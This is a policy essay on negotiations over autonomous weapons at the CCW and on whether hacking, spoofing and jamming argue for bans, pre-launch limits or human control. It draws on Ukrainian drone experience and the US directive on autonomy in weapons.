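In den Bosch put it back in June 2026, and the new wording became part of the draft report of 7 July. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that the text required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and testing to include "realistic and variable operational environments". "Variable" was a useful addition, but testing in varied weather and terrain isn't the same as testing against an opponent.

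### The argument over "predictable" and "reliable"

The chair circulated further suggestions in August that seem to have dropped "adequately", "realistic" and "variable". According to a United Nations transcript, several states tried to restore those words in the debate of 2 September.

Ukraine, Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep the predictability requirement. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability "cornerstones" of compliance with the law of war. Ukraine argued that the provision was common sense because any responsible user would want a reliable weapon.

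France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported the requirement but wanted to qualify it with "adequately" or "sufficiently". Singapore pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability states would have to meet. Britain also asked for "sufficiently" and wanted to remove "traceable", which it thought overlapped with "explainable".

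A standard without the word "adequately" would be impossible to meet, because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but including the word would let each state decide for itself what the standard required. Delegates argued over the word, but neither wording resolved the question the United Arab Emirates had raised.

Another objection was that the terms have no place in the existing law of war. Utrecht University's delegation, which also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, replied that the law presupposes predictability, an argument similar to the ICRC's. It conceded that the four technical terms were unclear and suggested spreading their substance through the text instead of listing them. For traceability, it proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that are detailed enough to reconstruct what a weapon did.

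States also disagreed about testing. Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic". Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish how a weapon performs. This is reasonable if the other method is a trial with real decoys, but the British wording wouldn't have required such a trial. Utrecht suggested testing in "representative and anticipated" environments. None of these speakers mentioned hacking, spoofing, jamming or decoys.

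### The last two days

Robert in den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he had added explanations of the disputed technical terms. He had also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that it "can be understood", because actual understanding is hard to guarantee.

The chair removed a paragraph from the December version that would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. States could have kept a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, which would include working out how to fool such weapons. Some delegations rejected the paragraph's "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that replacing it with "should" would dilute existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted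 the deletion. The paragraph would have put pressure on states before they bought a weapon, whereas the rule on foreseeable effects covers only its use.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference the following week, delegations described what the compromise had cost. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of that meeting, Austria complains that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. France listed four missing subjects:

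- legal reviews of modified weapons
- limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission parameters
- the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations
- the practical application of accountability

The first three are all relevant to deception. An army may have to modify a drone repeatedly as the enemy's decoys change, and a review after each major change would check whether the new version was still lawful. A drone that rewrites its parameters in the field may learn from whatever the enemy shows it. Unless states agree on the tests, they can all report that they tested a weapon while meaning very different things.

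The limits on mission parameters seem to have disappeared very late. Another United Nations transcript shows that shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye was still stating for the record how it understood a clause on that subject. Türkiye also declared that the report created no new obligations and didn't require constant, direct human control of a weapon.

The report defines the weapons it covers fairly broadly. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count even if its maker promised that operators always made the choice. A broader definition would also mean that any future rule on testing covered more weapons.

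### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group had asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiations on a draft protocol, with 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that seven countries had wanted a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

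The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and settled for a weaker commitment. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, conference president Julien Thöni said that states would spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, the word that replaced "negotiate". Whether the instrument will be legally binding remains undecided, and the consensus rule lets opponents of a treaty veto the outcome.

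Those opponents are a minority. The published counts of supporters vary widely because they measure different things:

- Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 76 states that backed negotiations based on the group's text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the 128.
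- The same organisation has recorded 130 states that support a legally binding instrument in general, including some outside the CCW.
- Halfway through the review conference, the campaign put support for a binding instrument at 98 states, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ziegler likewise reports nearly 100 in favour of binding negotiations, with the United States among the opponents.

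The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text from May 2025 to the start of the last session. The group changed the text in the days that followed, so the figure doesn't measure support for the version it adopted.

### The texts as requirements

The 2019 principle and the December 2025 rolling text have almost opposite gaps.

| Element | 2019 principle | December 2025 rolling text |
|---|---|---|
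| Threat | Hacking and data spoofing, with no description of the attacker | None named |
| Measure | None | None; effects must be foreseeable |
| Threshold | "Appropriate" safeguards | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| Test method | None | Testing, including realistic simulations |
| Assessor | None | The state itself, through a legal review |
| Consequence | None | A ban on use if effects can't be anticipated and limited |

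The principle mentions the danger without specifying who should assess it or what should follow. The rolling text specifies both but doesn't mention an opponent. A tester couldn't use either to show that a particular drone had failed, although the rolling text comes closer, because a reviewer could at least ask whether anyone knew how the drone behaved around decoys. The report adopted in September is probably no more precise about testing, since France listed the technical side of tests among its gaps.

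### Leaving the standards to national reviews

Many states would reply that a treaty should work this way, setting out the duty and leaving each state to apply it through a legal review of the weapon. States can take a decade to agree on a treaty, while an enemy can change its decoys in a week. Russia argues that each state should choose its own methods of control.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, already requires such reviews. It obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because that wording covers "some" circumstances, reviewers can take deception into account. They might find that a drone is lawful in an empty desert but not on a road where the enemy disguises civilian lorries, and the ministry could turn that finding into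 a restriction on the drone's use. Reviewers would need trial results and an error limit to reach such a finding, which could make a vague treaty duty testable.

Whether it does so depends on the quality of the reviews. Ukraine told the group that some parties to the protocol have no effective review procedure, while some states outside it do. Türkiye and the United States are not parties, and Türkiye insisted it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. States rarely publish their findings. The December text only encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, although Britain sees this as a way to build confidence in each other's standards. Stop Killer Robots wants every provision that prevents harm to become a legal requirement.

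Another weakness is the timing of reviews. Article 36 applies to new weapons, and the December text would have added reviews of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects targets. Britain preferred "material" to "significant", a term more familiar to reviewers. Under either wording, an army reviews a weapon after modifying it. A change in the enemy's decoys alone would not trigger a new review, and Directive 3000.09 has the same gap.

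The claim that treaties can't contain technical standards is also too strong. An annex to the CCW's protocol on landmines, as amended in 1996, requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work as a mine after 120 days. States could set a similar limit for the self-destruct mechanisms mentioned in the rolling text, since engineers can test those on a range.

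A fixed percentage limit on errors would work less well for deception, because new decoys could make it out of date within months. But a protocol could require each state to set its own error limit before a weapon's trials, and to review the weapon again when an enemy's methods change. At the September preparatory meeting, the United States suggested subgroups on specific technical issues, and France asked for expert discussion of tests. If such a subgroup is formed in the next two years, it could begin by restoring the mention of an opponent to the text.

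## Spoofing and hacking as reasons for a ban

The Geneva principles list hacking as a matter for safeguards and give other reasons for human responsibility. Some governments go further and treat hacking as one reason to ban at least some autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres published the views of governments and other organisations in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) counts 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign found that 47 of those 58 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Several states mentioned hacking, but usually as one of many dangers.

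### What governments asked for

Many of the states favour a "two-tier approach", which would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. States that worry about hacking disagree about whether it calls for a ban or regulation, and Russia wants no new rules.

| State | Danger it cites | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Hackers who change a weapon's functions and targets | A treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control and regulates others |
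| Serbia | Hacking, and false information that leads to wrong targets | A ban, or limits on production and monitoring of use |
| Pakistan | Cyberattacks, and rapid escalation in a crisis | A new CCW protocol with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Honduras | Hackers, and armed groups that tamper with weapons | Regulation that keeps weapons under full human control |
| Austria | Poor cybersecurity and weaknesses specific to AI | A treaty with bans on other grounds, and safety measures against these dangers |
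| Singapore | Cyber and adversarial AI threats | Robust design under its national principles, and the two-tier approach |
| Russia | Unauthorised access | "Maximum protection" against it, but no new international restrictions |

Serbia comes closest to using hacking as the main reason for a ban. It sees "a real possibility that the systems could be hacked", predicts death and destruction if that happens, and adds that it would be practically impossible to establish who was responsible. But even Serbia first argues that machines lack human morals, so nothing would restrain them from using excessive force.

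Costa Rica, which has no army, is mainly concerned about organised crime. It calls autonomous weapons "vulnerable to hacking" in a passage about drug traffickers and other armed groups, and expects that the skills needed to operate such weapons will encourage cybercrime. Honduras has similar fears, and states that it has "basic" autonomous weapons of its own and is taking basic cybersecurity measures. Pakistan gives the subject one sentence, after warnings about arms races and proliferation. Its proposed bans would depend on whether people control a weapon and can limit its effects, not on how easily someone could hack it.

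A state's concern about hacking is a poor indicator of whether it wants a ban. Austria is one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, but it lists cybersecurity among the safeguards for weapons that would remain legal. Russia opposes a treaty and proposes much the same safeguard. Singapore adopted its principles in 2021 without waiting for a treaty, and under one of them designers should keep "cyber and adversarial artificial intelligence threats in mind".

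Switzerland doesn't mention hacking, but its proposed ban on weapons that "could function outside of their defined parameters" might cover it. The phrase seems to describe a drone whose target list an intruder can rewrite. Read literally, though, it would cover almost any weapon that contains a computer, since a skilled enough intruder might subvert any of them.

Warnings about "losing control" are also easy to misread as warnings about hacking. Austria fears "humans losing control over the use of force", meaning that people will hand decisions to machines, not that an enemy will seize the machines. Sierra Leone worries that criminal networks and terrorists will buy or copy autonomous weapons, which wouldn't require hacking. It doesn't mention hacking, and neither do Egypt and Malawi, the other two African states that replied individually.

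Guterres's summary of the replies roughly shows how much weight states attach to hacking. Legal questions take up 19 numbered paragraphs, while "malicious cyberactivity" is one item in a list of technical risks. The summary also lists the characteristics that states thought would justify a ban, such as effects that nobody can predict or limit. Being easy to hack isn't among them, though preventing unauthorised access appears later as a way to reduce risk. Guterres's own call for a ban rests on the view that machines with the power to take lives are "morally repugnant".

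### What campaigners say

Campaign groups also give most weight to morality and law. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012, cites spoofing and cyberattacks in its criticism of Directive 3000.09. But it wants to ban weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and both bans could apply to a weapon that can't be spoofed or hacked.

Stop Killer Robots makes arguments that better encryption would not answer. *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024), its response to Guterres's report, primarily argues that machines targeting people crosses "a moral line". Its separate submission on military AI argues that software inevitably reproduces racism, sexism and other biases, and that using it to select people for attack reduces them to data.

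The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, has published two well-known open letters on autonomous weapons. The first, from 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It warned of an arms race and of weapons reaching terrorists and dictators, but not of hacking. The second, from 2017, came from the founders of robotics and AI companies and warned of "weapons hacked to behave in undesirable ways", but it asked the CCW's parties only to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers, without specifying a ban.

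The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts in robotics and AI founded in 2009, also replied to Guterres. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), which ICRAC co-founder Jürgen Altmann wrote with Frank Sauer, describes how two hostile swarms monitoring each other at close range could escalate by accident. If one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, the two could start exchanging fire before anyone intervened. Someone able to imitate the flame could start the same fight deliberately.

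### Capture, deception and escalation

These warnings combine three dangers that need different remedies. An enemy might capture a weapon and use it. The enemy might also trick a weapon into hitting civilians or friendly troops. Or a false sign of attack might cause a weapon to fire on a rival's forces and start a fight that neither government wanted.

Costa Rica and Honduras fear capture most. Autonomy could make it worse, because a hijacker who changes the target list of 100 autonomous drones doesn't need people to fly them, as they would with 100 remotely piloted drones. A corrupted software update might reach all the autonomous drones at once. But autonomy can also make capture harder, because a hijacker can't give orders in flight to a drone that accepts no radio commands after launch.

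Some forms of human control give hackers a way to interfere with a weapon. Luxembourg wants operators to have a "kill switch", and Pakistan wants users to be able to intervene at every stage. Both proposals require a communications link if the weapon is far from its operator. Engineers can reduce the danger by encrypting the link and building it to accept only an order to stop. A forged order would then end the mission without giving the hacker control of the weapon. The risk that hackers could take over a weapon is therefore a good argument for secure design and for limits on who may buy these weapons, but a weak one for banning autonomy.

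Deception is a better argument for a ban, at least for some weapons. If a drone picks out vehicles on roads that civilians use, and nobody can tell which disguises will fool it, the people most likely to die are civilians, whom the law of war is meant to protect. Serbia seems to have a similar risk in mind when it warns of incorrect information "causing wrong decisions and false targeting". The argument is much weaker for a torpedo that attacks only submarines in waters where no friendly submarine is operating. The risk of deception therefore supports a ban on certain uses, or on weapons that can't be confined to safe uses, more than a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets.

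Escalation is the main danger in Pakistan's reply, although Pakistan doesn't link it to hacking. It argues that fighting at machine speed would remove the time people need to defuse a crisis, particularly in tense regions with a history of accidental launches. A spoofed attack could exploit this lack of time, and it might come from a third country or an armed group that would benefit from a war between the two sides.

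Limits on the number of strikes help less against escalation than against deception, because a single missile that sinks a rival's patrol boat might be enough to start a war. Delay is more useful against escalation, and states could create it by agreeing that, outside an armed conflict, no autonomous weapon may fire on another state's forces until a person approves the strike. The difficult exception is a ship whose crew believes a missile is seconds away. The crew can't wait for a careful review, so a convincing false missile is especially dangerous in this case.

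### Would the argument lapse if weapons became robust?

An argument from vulnerability depends on the state of technology. The United States told Guterres that as engineers improve autonomous functions, these will probably be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. If engineers also made weapons very hard to hack or deceive, vulnerability would no longer be a reason to ban them. Egypt's argument doesn't depend on technology in this way, because Egypt holds that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, "it can never be programmed to determine what is ethical".

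Supporters of a ban can reply that a rule may depend on technology too. The CCW's protocol on landmines allows certain mines only if they reliably destroy themselves. States could similarly ban a class of autonomous weapon until its owners showed that it met an agreed standard of resistance to deception. The replies to Guterres include proposals that could help. Pakistan suggested a technical annex, which could contain guidance on testing, and Guterres's summary mentions one that states would update regularly. A draft protocol from 13 delegations, including Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines, provides for regular reviews and amendments.

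The standard for preventing escalation would have to be very strict. Suppose the armed robot boats of two rival navies pass each other 50 times a day, and on each pass there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that one of them mistakes something for an attack and fires. Over a year, the chance of at least one shot is about 17%. To get it below 1%, the navies would need an error rate of about 1 in 1.8 million, and testers would need more than five million error-free passes to show this with 95% confidence. Those tests would cover only accidents, though, and someone who wanted a war could keep trying new false signals until one worked.

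The objection therefore defeats the case for a permanent ban based on vulnerability alone, but not the case for a conditional ban. A conditional ban would require states to agree on a test and then trust each other's secret results, which might be harder than agreeing on the ban itself.

### Would it condemn crewed and remotely operated weapons too?

People can hack or deceive many weapons that have a human at the controls. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a remotely operated surveillance drone, apparently almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that his team had cut its link and used false navigation signals to make it land, while American officials blamed a malfunction. A human operator also approved the Patriot launch that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. If vulnerability alone justified a ban, it would be hard to explain why these weapons should stay legal.

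The best reply accepts that every weapon is somewhat vulnerable and argues that removing people makes the consequences worse. How well this argument works depends on the danger in question.

| Danger | Crewed weapon | Remotely operated weapon | Autonomous weapon with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The crew can notice tampering and refuse to fire | The link gives an intruder a way in, but the operator may notice | A hijacker can't reach it in flight, but nobody may notice earlier tampering |
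| Deception | The crew can be fooled, but may have other information | The operator relies largely on what the sensors send | The software decides alone |
| Escalation | The crew can hold fire and ask for orders | The operator can do the same while the link works | It may fire before anyone knows there is a problem |

The risk of capture does little to justify a ban on autonomy, because a remotely operated drone may be the easiest of the three to hijack. Deception is a reason for a ban only if the person in control has information that the enemy hasn't corrupted.

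The case against autonomy is strongest for escalation, because people can at least pause, though they don't always use the pause well. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats that almost certainly never took place. The commander at the scene cabled his doubts within hours and advised a full review before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes anyway, and Congress authorised wider use of force three days later. The government failed to use the time that human control gave it to discover the mistake, but two fleets of autonomous boats might have sunk each other before the first cable arrived.

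The objection also exposes a problem with how some states would define the scope of a ban. Germany argues that the Patriot shouldn't count as a lethal autonomous weapon because it is automatic rather than autonomous: its algorithms follow fixed rules instead of calculating probabilities. This distinction may be a reasonable way to protect missile defences from a ban. But fixed rules don't make a weapon hard to deceive, since an enemy who knows them can build a decoy that satisfies them. A ban based on Germany's distinction would exempt some weapons that are easy to fool and might cover some that are harder to fool.

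Supporters could apply the argument more consistently by requiring every weapon, crewed or not, to pass tests against hacking and deception. But the argument would then support a general safety standard, and they would need other reasons, such as speed or morality, to ban only autonomous weapons.

### Would armies avoid such weapons anyway?

One argument against a ban is that armies will reject easily hacked weapons anyway, since no general wants a weapon that an enemy can take over. A ban would then mainly stop armies from using weapons that are hard to hack. Russia's call for maximum protection against unauthorised access and Singapore's principles both suggest that governments take the danger seriously without a treaty.

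The incentive is stronger for some of the three dangers than for others. An army suffers most of the harm if an enemy captures its drones or tricks them into hitting its own troops, but other people suffer most of it if a decoy leads a drone to kill civilians in enemy territory. The incentive is weaker still for escalation, because each side may gain from firing faster even though both suffer if a war starts by mistake. Pakistan expects states to feel compelled to acquire autonomous weapons once their rivals have them, and a state in that position might knowingly accept a drone that is easier to deceive than it would like.

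Armies also can't avoid weaknesses they don't know about or don't believe in. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Officials in charge of some of the programmes thought their weapons were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. These officials had good reason to want secure weapons, but a successful attack by a tester is easier to dismiss than one by an enemy, and they also had budgets and deadlines to meet.

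The incentive is probably weaker still when one country builds a weapon and another uses it. Human Rights Watch notes that Directive 3000.09 permits sales abroad, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the weapons. A buyer with only basic cybersecurity may be unable to inspect the software or keep intruders out. If criminals took over the buyer's drones, they could kill its citizens, while the manufacturer would suffer some damage to its reputation.

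If armies really would reject weapons that are easy to turn against them, a rule against such weapons would mainly restrict careless armies. How much it restricted careful ones would depend on how states wrote it. A ban on all weapons that select their own targets would take away missile defences that armies value, whereas a rule against fielding weapons that have failed an agreed deception test would mostly forbid what careful armies already avoid.

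## Jamming as an argument against a live human link

An enemy can jam the signal that Luxembourg's proposed kill switch depends on, and a rule requiring live human approval for every attack has the same weakness. If the weapon breaks off whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link, and commanders who expect this may not launch the weapon at all. Some officials and analysts therefore argue that enemy interference, which others cite as a reason for human control, makes the strictest kind of control unworkable.

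Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, gives the fullest recent version of this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He calls human approval of every lethal attack "effectively dead". Such approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He describes a belt about 25 km deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal and jammers routinely cut operators' links.

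The idea is older than the current fighting. C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018) predicted a need for vehicles that could get through interference on their own. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) argued that better jamming should make American leaders reconsider their reluctance about autonomous weapons. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book on AI in war, told Fortune (2026) that some drones have to operate without human guidance when an enemy jams their signals.

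Serving officials tend to be more guarded. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American formations must expect to be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). This supports the argument's premise, but it doesn't follow that machines should choose the targets. Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who said there "must be a human in the loop" and also wanted to be able to remove the human "when required". Ukraine, which has more experience of jamming than almost any other country, officially keeps people in decisions to attack.

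A parallel argument is that people are too slow even when the link works. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved an unpublished targeting doctrine under which AI could start some steps of the process under human supervision, partly to save time. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, also relays an official's assurance that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets by themselves. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, adds in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, but that claim needs a better source. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September drew the opposite lesson, warning that people may not be able to authenticate AI targeting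 fast enough. For a gun on a crewed ship, speed is the stronger argument because the crew can reach the controls without a radio, while jamming matters more for a drone many kilometres away.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The most common Ukrainian-built strike drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. Her interviewees estimated that letting software steer the final approach raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

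These are interviewees' estimates, and some interviewees sell the software. The starting success rate also varies within the study, which elsewhere gives 10–15% for most missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. For those pilots, the software might only double the rate. A strike can also count as a success if it hits any part of a tank without destroying it.

The figures don't show how many drones jamming brings down, and Bondar doesn't estimate it. She lists jamming as one of four causes of failure, along with pilots' mistakes, moving targets, and hills or buildings that block the signal. Some of the jamming is Ukraine's own. Part of the improvement would therefore remain even if Russia stopped jamming. Blocked signals also matter for policy, because a drone that always broke off when it lost contact would abandon some attacks just because it had flown behind a hill.

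A pilot can still choose the target when the jammer has a short range. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200–300 m. A Ukrainian pilot can confirm a target from farther away, on average about 1 km in combat, and then hand over to software that locks on and steers the drone. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the jammer reaches 300 m, the pilot loses contact only for the last 15 seconds. Long-range jammers are a bigger problem because they can cut the link before the pilot has seen anything to attack. One widely used system lets the pilot lock the drone's height, speed and direction so that it can cross the jammed area, but the pilot needs a working link on the far side to pick a target.

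Later reports describe a similar division of labour. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says that a strike 20 km away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without AI guidance. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots still flew the drones by hand and left the last stretch to neural networks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) also distinguishes narrow functions such as final guidance from fully AI-powered drones. Even the narrow functions were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and built nearly two million drones of all kinds that year.

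The one reported exception comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has claimed that ten drones chose and killed Russian soldiers by themselves near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ukraine has not confirmed this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that the drones cut their own communications link. If so, the test may show what the software could do, but not that jamming forced the operators to use it.

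Ukrainian forces have also kept the human link by using fibre-optic drones, which send video and commands through a thin cable that unspools in flight, so there is no radio signal to jam. These made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. The figure covers only one force and doesn't measure how often the drones hit their targets, and cables can snag and limit a drone's range. But the shift counts against the view that jamming has ended live control. Carey acknowledges the cables, and claims only that approval of each attack can't be the main safeguard.

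### Which kinds of control survive a lost link

The jamming argument is often aimed at "human control" in general, but a lost link affects different kinds of control differently.

| Kind of control | What a person does | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Confirms a particular target | An earlier approval can still apply to that target, but nobody can approve another |
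| Supervision with power to abort | Watches the attack and can stop it | Lost, unless the weapon stops by itself |
| Limits set before launch | Sets the area, time, types of target and number of strikes | Survive if the weapon can still tell where it is and what time it is |

Jamming makes it unworkable to require that someone be able to stop every weapon until the moment it strikes, but a rule can still require someone to choose every target, provided the choice comes before the link fails and the weapon can stick to it.

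### A target that moves after contact is lost

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a missile launcher parked at a crossroads. The drone is 2 km away when its link fails and the launcher drives off. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 100 seconds to reach the crossroads. A launcher travelling at 36 km/h could be up to 1 km away by then.

If the drone has already locked on, it can follow the launcher, and the operator's choice of target still holds. A lock at 2 km would be lucky, because that is about the maximum distance at which the Ukrainian software can lock on. Manufacturers told Bondar that their systems can hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. The lock might also jump to a passing vehicle. Even a perfect lock preserves only part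 of the operator's judgment. If the launcher stops beside a full bus, an operator with a link could call off the attack, but a drone without one would continue unless its software could recognise the danger to the passengers.

If the drone hasn't locked on, it will find an empty crossroads. It could break off, or it could search for something that looks like a launcher. A search might find the right vehicle, but the drone would be selecting a target itself, regardless of what its operator approved two minutes earlier.

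The risk of a search depends heavily on what the enemy has done to deceive the drone. Suppose the launcher is near nine ordinary lorries, and the drone meets the ten vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it takes for a launcher. If it recognises the real launcher 90% of the time and mistakes each lorry for one 1% of the time, the chance that it attacks a lorry is about 5%. If the enemy has disguised three of the lorries so well that the drone always mistakes them for launchers, the chance is about 78%. A commander who allowed the search because 5% seemed acceptable would have no way to tell the drone about the disguises.

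### The lost-communications rule in Directive 3000.09

The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, which did not require a live link at the moment of impact, the drone in the example could have kept following the launcher but could not have looked for another target.

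The 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 omits the 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage new targets on their own when communications are degraded or lost. The equivalent paragraph now only exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. The directive still lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, and a weapon must still stop or consult its operator if it can't keep to its commander's limits. But losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to stop, so a drone that can still finish on time and in the right area may continue.

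The change is smaller than it looks. In 2012 the department could approve a weapon that fell outside the rule after senior officials reviewed it. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to search for new targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs senior review too.

The omission matters more for behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose a software fault makes the drone lock on to the nearest vehicle whenever its link drops. In 2012 this would have broken an explicit design rule. Now it counts as a failure, and officials have to reduce such failures to "acceptable levels". The old rule was also unusually easy to test. An officer could cut the link 300 times and count the attacks on vehicles nobody had selected, which under the rule should be zero. The department could restore the rule in the pending revision without requiring a live link.

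Both editions of the directive exclude munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. A single-use fibre-optic drone with a human pilot would therefore seem to fall outside it. The difficulty for the directive comes from drones without cables, which can be jammed. The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges* argues that the contest between drones and jammers makes it harder for commanders to apply the policy. In his Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako wants the Pentagon to spell out when people may be out of the loop, because otherwise units under heavy jamming may decide for themselves.

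### What a weapon should do without a link

The simplest response is to make the weapon abort by default when jamming cuts the link. This does little harm if the drone is reusable and can fly home and try again. But a single-use drone that aborts is usually lost, and an enemy that knows the rule can protect any site with a strong enough jammer. Those drawbacks may be acceptable near a town. If the target is in an empty area and is shelling friendly troops, aborting could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

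Better radios make jamming less likely to cut the link. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated them. Another American company, Shield AI, gave its V-BAT reconnaissance drone a stronger signal that hops between frequencies. Bondar reports that in 2024 a V-BAT passed a trial against seven jammers, then flew 95 km into contested territory and sent back the position of an air-defence battery for a rocket strike. The drone also had software for navigating without satellites, so the trial didn't test the radio alone. The V-BAT is also much larger and more expensive than an FPV drone, and an army that loses thousands of drones can't give each one such equipment.

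Carey would rely mainly on limits set before launch. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each a risk rating, a maximum level of autonomy and a time when the permission expires. A drone could attack by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, but might need direct human control near a hospital. It would change modes when it crossed a line on its stored map, using a clock and motion sensors that work without radio or satellite signals. Position estimates from motion sensors drift, so the cells need margins. If the drone could be 300 m off course and a village lies 200 m beyond the edge of a cell, it shouldn't attack by itself there.

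This plan keeps a human decision that jamming can't block, but the decision can go out of date. If refugees walk into an "empty" cell after launch, nobody can warn the drone. A permission that expires after ten minutes carries much less of this risk than one that lasts all afternoon. Carey admits that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work", and he doesn't say how reliable a drone must be to earn each rating.

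The jamming argument also tends to leave out deception. An enemy who can jam a link can often also send false navigation signals and put out decoys, so the drone may have to choose its own targets just when its data is least trustworthy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that electronic warfare and adversarial inputs make reliance on autonomy a weakness that an opponent can exploit. Bondar, however, reports that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, though she gives no error rates and says developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy adapts. ARI can't put much faith in a working link either, because it thinks that supervision with a power to abort becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions.

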